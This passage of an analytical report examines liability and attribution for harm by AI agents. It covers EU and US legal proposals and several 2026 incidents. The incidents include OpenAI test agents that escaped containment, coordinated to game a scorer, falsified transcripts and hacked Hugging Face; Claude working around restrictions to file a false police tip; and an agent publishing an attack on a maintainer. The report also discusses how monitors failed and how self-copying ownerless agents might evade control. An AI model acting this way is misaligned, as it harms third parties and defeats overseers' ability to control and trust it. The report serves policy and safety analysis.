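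These positions conflict less than they seem to. Herbosch's case is strong where an operator forgot an ordinary precaution, because courts have long judged such mistakes. Weil's and Rossini's concern is better founded for developers, because victims have to prove carelessness by a company whose tests and training data they have never seen.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further towards treating software as an ordinary product. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. The revised directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive.

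The new directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one if the claimant shows it is likely. A claimant against an AI developer might therefore win without fully explaining why the model acted as it did.

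The neighbouring company would get none of these benefits, because only individuals can claim under the directive. But if the company stored family photographs for its customers and the agent deleted them, a customer could claim, because the directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose shopping agent paid too much for a sofa would have to claim under some other law.

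Developers also have a reason to monitor their products after release. Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A developer that never looks for dangerous behaviour in a released agent could struggle to know which updates are necessary.

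The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the neighbour more. It was meant for victims, including businesses, who had to prove that someone was at fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The neighbour would therefore depend on the negligence law of the country where it sued.

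### The American bills of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and expose operators and developers to criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a separate test for each. An operator would be liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

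The test for developers is easier to meet. Almost any developer of a strong coding model should know that it can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. In the stray test, the security firm didn't know that its agent would attack anyone, so it would probably not be liable under the bill, however careless it had been. The neighbour would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law to hold the firm liable. This seems backwards for an accident that a short address list would have prevented. The test for operators makes more sense for the break-in, where the intruder knows what he wants the agent to do.

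Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a different proposal on 7 October, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Targeted News Service describes it as a discussion draft. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft would therefore help the neighbour if the model got around the firm's limits even though both the developer and the firm had been careful.

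Strict liability for developers could also make operators less careful, if they expect the developer to pay. A developer could use its contracts to require, for instance, that customers who run security tests set address lists, or to recover its losses from those who don't. Gabison and Xian stress that AI providers may resist liability because they can't anticipate how customers will use their systems, and that both sides need contracts to divide the risk. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download often has no such contract and can't see the logs, so strict liability would be much harder on it and might lead it to stop publishing its strongest models.

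The Trump administration opposes new rules but not liability. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, also told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the problem. The dispute is largely about whether current law already makes creators liable, which it mostly doesn't when an agent hacks a stranger without anyone's intent or carelessness.

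At the Senate hearing, Republicans including Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call. That is a reason to worry about the cost of any new liability, but not a reason to make an agent's victims bear that cost instead. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argues that courts and states may lack the resources, knowledge and uniformity to set clear standards while safety practices are still changing. This is a serious objection to the Hawley-Murphy bill, which would ask courts to decide which safeguards are reasonable, but a weaker one to Trahan's draft, under which courts wouldn't need to judge the developer's care.

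The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Supporters would have to introduce their proposals again.

### Rules that start with a known defendant

All these rules help only a claimant who has already found someone to sue. They differ in whom the claimant has to find and in how much the defendant's monitoring matters.

| Rule | Whom the claimant must find | How monitoring matters |
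|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, or their employer | Failing to monitor can itself be the carelessness |
| US product liability | A company in the supply chain | It matters little if liability is strict |
| CFAA | A person who intended the access | Alerts can show what that person knew |
| California's AB 316 | A developer, modifier or user of the AI | It matters only to the underlying claim |
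| New EU directive | The manufacturer or, in some cases, an importer or distributor | It can reveal that a safety update is necessary |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | The operator or the developer | It could count as a reasonable safeguard |
| CLAIM Act draft | The developer | The developer is liable even if it monitored well |

A few rules shift the work of identifying who is liable from the victim to someone else. Under the EU directive, a victim who can't identify a responsible company in the Union can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month can be liable itself, which gives it a reason to keep records. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, has a related rule for deployers, who use or operate AI systems. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025),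 a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer has disappeared, the victim could still pursue the deployer, but would have to know who that is.

Lior also considers market share liability, which some US courts have used when victims could not tell which company made the product that harmed them. In the best-known case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug to claim damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Suppose the neighbour could show only that the agent ran on one of three models, with market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The developers would pay $120,000, $72,000 and $48,000. But the drug was essentially the same whoever made it, while one model may go wrong ten times as often as another, so a careful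 developer would pay for accidents caused by a careless one's model.

Better logs wouldn't be enough by themselves. Srinivasan (2026) calls for logging at every handoff between agents, identity standards that connect agents to developers, and rules for dividing fault when several developers' agents act together. In the United States, the neighbour could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order an internet provider to disclose whose address the requests came from. That would probably lead to the security firm, which rents its servers openly. If an intruder had rented a server with a stolen card, the same order might lead only to the card's owner.

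## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to customers, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a practice target through a particular software flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on an isolated computing environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

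OpenAI was the developer, operator and principal of these agents, so nobody had to divide responsibility among several companies. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face also had detailed logs. Attribution should have been about as easy as it ever gets, but it took nine days after the first break-in to discover whose agents they were.

### Who knew what, and when

The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. The table combines OpenAI's August technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

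| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test scanned OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert went off after agents overloaded a server | OpenAI, which found that agents had taken over the server and shut it down |
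| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents reached the internet again | Nobody, on OpenAI's account |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which it had already contained | Hugging Face knew what the agents had done but not which model powered them |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI didn't yet connect it with its own agents |
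| 19 July | An alert went off about agents attacking OpenAI's own servers | OpenAI, which saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

On 17 July, OpenAI was making inquiries as an ordinary customer worried about what an intruder might have taken, unaware that the intruder was a group of its own agents.

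The alert two days later concerned attacks on OpenAI's own servers, which, according to OpenAI, also played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. Neither company had connected the evidence alone, and they might have taken longer to do so if other agents hadn't set off an alarm.

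California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a different account. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. The summary of AISI's letter to the prime minister gives a similar account. In OpenAI's more detailed timeline, OpenAI made the first contact on 20 July. But the accounts agree on the important point that OpenAI's own monitoring had found agents misbehaving inside its network but had not found the attack on another company.

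### How many agents took part?

Accounts of the attack mention hundreds of agents, 1,200 agents or tens of thousands of actions. The best source for these numbers is an investigation by researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that:

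- OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents.
- About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.
- About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

The 1,200 in SC Magazine UK's headline, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, is the count for the message board, while California's "hundreds" refers to the attack. The attackers were at most about 3.5% of the agents launched. Hugging Face counted actions instead of agents, and its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events.

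These are still estimates. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, by making it look as though the agents had run a different command. The falsification was small in scale. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% unless the investigators read a different kind of record.

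OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could avoid disqualification. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never built that check.

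### Hugging Face found the harm but not the culprit

Hugging Face's inspection worked fairly well, and neither it nor the response that followed required knowing who the attacker was. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts picked out the intrusion, and AI agents then reconstructed the attack from the log in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its platform.

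But the log didn't show who was responsible. Hugging Face thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or might be running a freely available model. The cause was actually an accident, a test that had escaped from OpenAI, and Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention that kind of possibility.

Investigators at Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which refused because the material was full of attack commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out, which was the same problem as with the paid test and the break-in, but in reverse. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. A verified-access programme for security staff might have helped if Hugging Face had enrolled before the attack.

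Identifying who ran the agents was useful for more than assigning legal blame. Hugging Face could stop the attack on its own systems, but only the agents' operator could stop them from attacking someone else. Within a day of connecting its agents to the attack, OpenAI had blocked the test from running and begun removing the files they had left with the outside company. It also looked for other victims and found that the agents had used an account belonging to one of that company's customers and had broken into an application run by a customer of another company.

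### The alerts before the break-in

Most of the evidence on monitors concerns how often they miss harmful actions or raise false alarms. OpenAI's alarms were correct, so its problem was different. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the scan to ExploitGym and learned that the agents were using a software package server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

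OpenAI doesn't say why the staff made this decision. Scanning a network may not have seemed alarming in a test of hacking ability, so the staff may have had trouble telling the assigned task from an escape. OpenAI could have stopped the agents during the two weeks between the decision and the attack on Hugging Face.

After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI responded much more firmly. It shut down the compromised server, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's maker. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and within two days agents had found another way through the same software. OpenAI had fixed the first flaw, but the agents still had impossible tasks and plenty of time to look for another. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, though other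 staff had seen it in May and June. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The agents also wrote openly about the message board in their reasoning. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others, and some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task before they joined in. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. A program that checked their reasoning for unexpected communication would probably have found the board the same evening, two and a half days before the attack. OpenAI now plans to expand this kind of monitoring.

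Even with better detection, someone would have needed the authority to stop the test. A company could decide in advance that any unauthorised internet access stops a test until a named person approves a restart. This would sometimes interrupt a harmless experiment for a few hours, but that seems much less serious than a break-in at another company.

### Did shared credentials hide the agents?

OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for the package server, which creates the same difficulty as a key shared among sub-agents. The credential was also a security weakness, and in June agents used it as a starting point for obtaining administrator rights.

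The shared credential probably did little to delay the tracing, though. In June OpenAI's staff connected the scan to the right test anyway. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the credential from new research tasks, so it can't be why nobody recognised the agents the following week. The server also didn't keep different users' activity apart, and any agent with ordinary permission to install software could leave messages there. Later, investigators could follow individual agents through their transcripts and the names the agents gave themselves, such as PHASEONE10841.

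Knowing which of the 700 agents took a particular step would hardly matter in a lawsuit, because OpenAI ran all of them, but it matters more for prevention. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board during the periods when it was active. If each agent had had its own credentials and someone had been watching the board, OpenAI could have cut off that agent first, although others might have taken over its role.

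The stolen credentials were a bigger obstacle to tracing. They belonged to real Hugging Face users, so tracing them would have led to people whose only mistake was leaving a password-like token in public. An agent ID wouldn't have solved this unless Hugging Face had required one, because the agents had good reason to present a stolen token instead. Some designs for agent IDs require a token to be used together with a private key. If Hugging Face's tokens had worked this way, copying one would not have been enough to log in, and the attribution technology would have helped mainly by blocking access rather than by showing who was responsible.

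### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the attack. It tested three of them:

- **Filters on dangerous requests.** These normally block hacking tasks before they reach the model. According to OpenAI's evaluations, they would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe.
- **Instructions to stay within bounds.** OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. It compared the simple instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and software of Codex, its coding product. With the Codex setup, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it had been.
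- **Automatic review.** In this Codex feature, another model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

The filters provide the weakest support. ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so filters that flag hacking would also flag an agent doing exactly what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had turned them off because they would have blocked the whole test, not just the attack.

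The result for the instructions is more encouraging, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the rate "can drop" this far. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about 7 would have remained. They would have found much less than 700 did, especially because the attack depended on agents cooperating. But even one agent could still have done serious damage by finding a way in and publishing it.

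OpenAI's test of automatic review resembles Anthropic's use of planted commands, except that OpenAI already knew the records contained an attack. OpenAI doesn't report how many records it tested or how often the reviewer flags harmless actions. Replaying a record also can't show how an agent would have reacted to being blocked. These agents had already spent days trying to deceive a scorer, so some would presumably have tried to deceive the reviewer too.

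Even if we accept all three results, they show only that a monitor would have raised an alarm, which OpenAI's existing tools had already done in June. The results may also help OpenAI's opponents in court, because they suggest that it had effective safeguards and left them off. OpenAI replies that some safeguards would have spoiled the measurement. That is convincing for a filter that blocks hacking, but much less so for a reviewer that only alerts a person, because OpenAI could have run one without changing what the agents could do.

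### The states respond

Once OpenAI had identified itself, officials could apply the law without any system for tracing agents. The first official response came from 15 states. The Iowa Attorney General's Office announced their letter to the company on 3 August in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states directed OpenAI to preserve all materials about the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also argued that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

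Alabama, one of the 15, went further later that month. Its attorney general announced a subpoena, a legal order to provide information, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the state wanted to know whether OpenAI had violated Alabama's consumer protection laws. The coalition's letter had also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the hack. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities.

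Attorneys general have two reasons to use consumer law, even though the victim was a company and the agents weren't dealing with consumers. They can enforce it themselves, without waiting for Hugging Face to sue. It also lets them focus on what OpenAI told the public about its safety, which is easier to prove than how 700 agents behaved.

California served its own subpoena at the end of September as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. One main claim in the complaint is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, partly by promising strict controls it didn't have. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public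 nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as safety.

Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to access Hugging Face's servers. Having to prove that would be a serious obstacle under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Foreseeability will probably matter more. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's technical report describes a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

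Both descriptions are partly right. Nobody could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face because of a false belief about how OpenAI would score them. But a court will probably care more about the general danger than the exact sequence of events, and by 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a server meant to help contain them. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That would make a further escape easier to foresee, though the number means little unless we know how serious those incidents were and which came before July.

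The complaint asks for an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue. Barmann (2026) writes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists penalties instead. The difference matters to Hugging Face because penalties go to the government instead of compensating a victim, as damages do.

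The penalties might also be small. The Unfair Competition Law normally allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court could reach a far larger figure by counting every customer OpenAI misled. The injunction is probably the more powerful remedy, since it could require better containment and monitoring. Holding OpenAI responsible would then have led to inspection of its agents that a judge could enforce.

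OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Other companies have had similar incidents, but citing them as a legal defence has the same weakness as the tug company's argument in *The T.J. Hooper*, because a whole industry can be careless. Those incidents better support applying the same rules to OpenAI's competitors.

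The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The complaint accuses it of stonewalling and says it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state as saying that "far more is required". Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively. Wijk and colleagues, who received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, found the company very forthcoming. These accounts can all be accurate, because a company may reasonably prefer to show its logs to researchers who will help it understand them than to a government that may use them in court. But a state investigating harm to the public can't rely on researchers the company invited.

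The court has not yet decided whether California's allegations are true, but the lawsuit may already make companies less willing to disclose incidents. According to Boone, the state's evidence includes OpenAI's admission in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. A company that had looked less carefully, or published less, would have given the state less to use. Wijk and colleagues admit that a similar danger influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A legal duty to report serious incidents would reduce the advantage of staying quiet, at least for incidents that a company has already noticed.

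### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a less damaging set of incidents, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

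In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam, so a fairly simple check of its content kept detectives from wasting time on it, even though nobody knew an AI had sent it. But the check gave nobody a reason to look for the sender. Anthropic had to make the connection itself, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

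Two months is much longer than the nine days in the Hugging Face case, even though Anthropic had far less to work out. A likely reason is that nobody was looking. Hugging Face had a damaged network to investigate, while the police had only received another piece of spam. Small harms are probably harder to trace than large ones for this reason, so an agent that causes thousands of them could go unnoticed for a long time.

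The police could have identified the sender sooner by requiring proof of identity with every tip. But that would do more harm than good on a murder tip line, because frightened witnesses might stay silent. Anthropic could have prevented the false tip with much less downside by running its tests on copies of websites, where an agent can submit anything without it reaching the real site.

### An agent with an unnamed operator

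In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the software library Matplotlib, turned down a code change from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name, accusing him of prejudice against AI contributors and speculating about his motives.

Shambaugh had inspected the code contribution, as maintainers normally do, and kept it out of the library. But nobody with the power to stop the blog post seems to have read it before it appeared. He controlled only his own project, so the agent could publish somewhere else. The website's host might have removed the post, but by then people could already have copied it.

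Attribution was also incomplete. The agent used the same public name for its code and its blog, so everyone could see that it had written the post. Other projects could then refuse its contributions, which is enough for the reputation approach to accountability. The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and denied having told it to write the attack. Shambaugh couldn't easily check this explanation, and he had no identified person to sue.

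| Case | What inspection caught | Who traced the agent | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim detected and contained the intrusion | OpenAI, with evidence from the victim | Nine days from the first break-in | State investigations and California's lawsuit |
| Philadelphia tip | The police marked the tip as spam | Anthropic | About two months, including the time to report it | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |
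| Shambaugh | He rejected the code, but nobody stopped the post | Nobody has publicly linked it to a legal name | Still incomplete | An anonymous explanation from the operator |

In the two cases with a known operator, the operator did most of the tracing, using records the victim couldn't see. OpenAI and Anthropic are large companies with security teams, reputations to protect and good reason to expect someone would eventually find out. Shambaugh's anonymous critic had much less to lose by staying hidden, and might never have come forward.

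## What if an agent has no findable owner, or none who controls it?

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had an operator, who eventually came forward anonymously. Tracing can fail more completely. Suppose again that an agent shuts down the neighbouring company's ordering system and costs it $240,000. The neighbour may find no owner, because the agent runs on a freely downloaded model on a private computer, or because it pays for its own server. It may find several companies whose agents shared the job, with no record of which agent went wrong. Or it may find a single owner who took every reasonable precaution and couldn't have foreseen the accident. A better register of owners would help with only some of these problems.

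### Agents without an owner

Most untraceable agents probably have an owner who is hiding. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home needs no account with a developer, and can use a straw principal wherever a service demands a name. Ordinary detective work may still find the owner. Clark and Landau, in *Untangling Attribution* (2010), note that almost all online crime involves money, which investigators can often follow.

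In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026), founder of the AI Rights Institute, points out that California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face attack because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez then imagines a harder case, in which someone sets up an agent called Lucy with web access, an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Lucy creates a new wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez writes that nobody has documented such an agent, but that no current technology would prevent one. That seems right for the separate steps, since the Hugging Face attackers stole credentials, took over servers and stored files with an outside company. Paying rent on the server would be harder, because Lucy would need a steady income.

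*Operational Agency* (2026) explains that an AI system is only property under current law, so the neighbour couldn't sue Lucy. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers a similar case, an "Orphan AI" whose creator it calls Parent. If the law treats the agent as property, Parent is responsible for harm from using it as a tool. The agent couldn't found a corporation under existing rules, which require legal persons to oversee one. If lawmakers dropped that requirement, the agent could run its own company, and even responsible programming by Parent might not prevent what the agent did next. The neighbour could still find Parent, but Parent would have a good defence.

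*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that granting legal personhood to an ownerless agent could be a practical way to manage the risk it poses. It argues against assuming that only criminals and spammers will leave harmful agents without owners, because a harmless agent could become harmful if it or the world around it changes. For example, an agent might keep maintaining a free archive on a prepaid server after its owner dies, then start overloading the websites it copies when those sites change their software. Personhood would let the victims sue the agent, but a court couldn't collect the judgment from a wallet if only the agent had the key.

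Even an ownerless agent runs on a computer that belongs to somebody. Clark and Landau distinguish between stopping an attack, which requires finding the machines it comes from, and punishing the attacker, which requires finding a person. Lucy's hosting company could switch off the server without anyone learning who created Lucy. If Lucy had copied itself to ten other hosts, the neighbour would need help from all ten, and copies on hacked home computers would be even harder to remove.

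### Chains of agents

An attacker can break into one computer, use it to break into another and attack the target from there. Clark and Landau call this a multi-stage attack and consider it the hardest kind to deter. The same could happen with agents. Suppose the intruder hijacks a travel company's agent, uses it to hijack an accountant's agent and makes that one probe the shop. The accountant's agent signs every request correctly, so the shop has strong evidence against the accountant, even though she is also a victim.

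Clark and Landau therefore conclude that attaching a personal identity to all internet traffic would do little against sophisticated attacks. The names of the intermediate machines' owners don't lead to the attacker. An investigator needs a record, at each machine, of where its instructions came from. If each owner has an independent 80% chance of keeping a usable log and handing it over, the investigator can follow a chain of three machines about 51% of the time and a chain of six about 26%. Attackers can lower these odds by routing the attack through countries that rarely investigate, and Clark and Landau mention anecdotal evidence that attackers do this.

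One proposal, offered only as an illustration, is for home routers to log connections under the user's control. If a user failed to keep the log, the internet provider would log the traffic instead, so the penalty would be a loss of privacy. This seems heavy-handed for households but more reasonable for companies that run agents.

A chain can also hide the cause of an accident without an attack. In an ordinary chain of services, each company can complain to the one that sent it the request. Srinivasan argues that existing liability rules fail when agents from different companies choose one another while they work. The security firm's agent might use a mapping agent from another company, and that agent might use a password-testing agent from a third. The firm might never learn that either took part.

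| Legal rule | What it assumes | Why the chain doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for component parts | A manufacturer chose fixed parts in advance | The agents chose one another during the job |
| An employer's liability | Someone authorised the agent's specific actions | No person chose this combination of agents |
| Liability of joint wrongdoers | Evidence shows what each one contributed | Nobody recorded what passed between the agents |

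Gabison and Xian are more optimistic about the victim's chances. They write that courts fall back on joint and several liability when they can't separate the causes. This rule lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, so the neighbour could collect $240,000 from whichever company has the money. But many US states have restricted the rule, and the neighbour would normally still have to show that the company being sued did something wrong. Gabison and Xian add that if a system is too opaque, a court may infer carelessness from the accident itself, which would remove much of that burden.

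Sharing the loss also weakens the incentive to prevent it. If three companies expect to split such losses equally, a company that pays to prevent a $240,000 accident saves itself only $80,000. One of Srinivasan's suggestions is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it can prove otherwise. The neighbour would then know whom to sue. But Gabison and Xian point out that putting liability only on the coordinator gives nobody a reason to improve the other agents. The coordinator's developer could use contracts to recover its losses from the other agents' makers, but it would need logs to prove whose agent had failed.

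Complete logs might still not settle who was at fault. Suppose the firm's agent asks for a map of "the shop's network". The mapping agent includes the neighbour, because the shop and the neighbour rent from the same host, and the password-testing agent then tries every address on the map. The logs would show what each agent did, but a court would have to decide which company should have checked the addresses.

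### Blaming the nearest person

When the cause of an accident is hard to establish, people may blame whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation at their expense.

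At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports focused on human error, although the plant's design and poor maintenance had contributed heavily.

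The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, also had misleading information. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and one pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped its stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

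Elish chose well-known accidents and studied public perceptions more than court decisions, so we can't infer from these cases how often such blame occurs. In both cases, the operators also made real mistakes. The Therac-25 is a counterexample. Software in this radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already traced it to the manufacturer. A thorough investigation can therefore protect the people nearest to an accident.

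The tester who approves an agent's commands is an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven. If a tester approves 200 commands in a day and one of them shuts down the neighbour's system, a signed log will show her approval but not how little time she had to think about it. Better attribution could make this problem worse, because it identifies a person whether or not that person had much control. Making the security firm pay is fairer to her, but a firm that already takes every useful precaution can respond only by using fewer agents.

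### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs to influence agents directly in such cases. Thin identity isn't enough for that, because it only ties an AI's action to a human. The law would also need thick identity, which identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals, so that a sanction can affect what it does.

They illustrate the difference with a story set in 2030. A user taps "Yes" when Claude offers to improve her internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends out small open-source agents. Three months later, two FBI agents tell her that her home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the agent that approved the change.

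Thin identity could lead investigators to the user, but punishing her would do little to prevent the next incident. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a legal system that could punish Walmart when an employee commits murder, but could never punish the employee. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but the employee knows his own plans and can easily choose not to kill. Developers and users likewise know only some of the goals an AI agent pursues, and checking its every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating.

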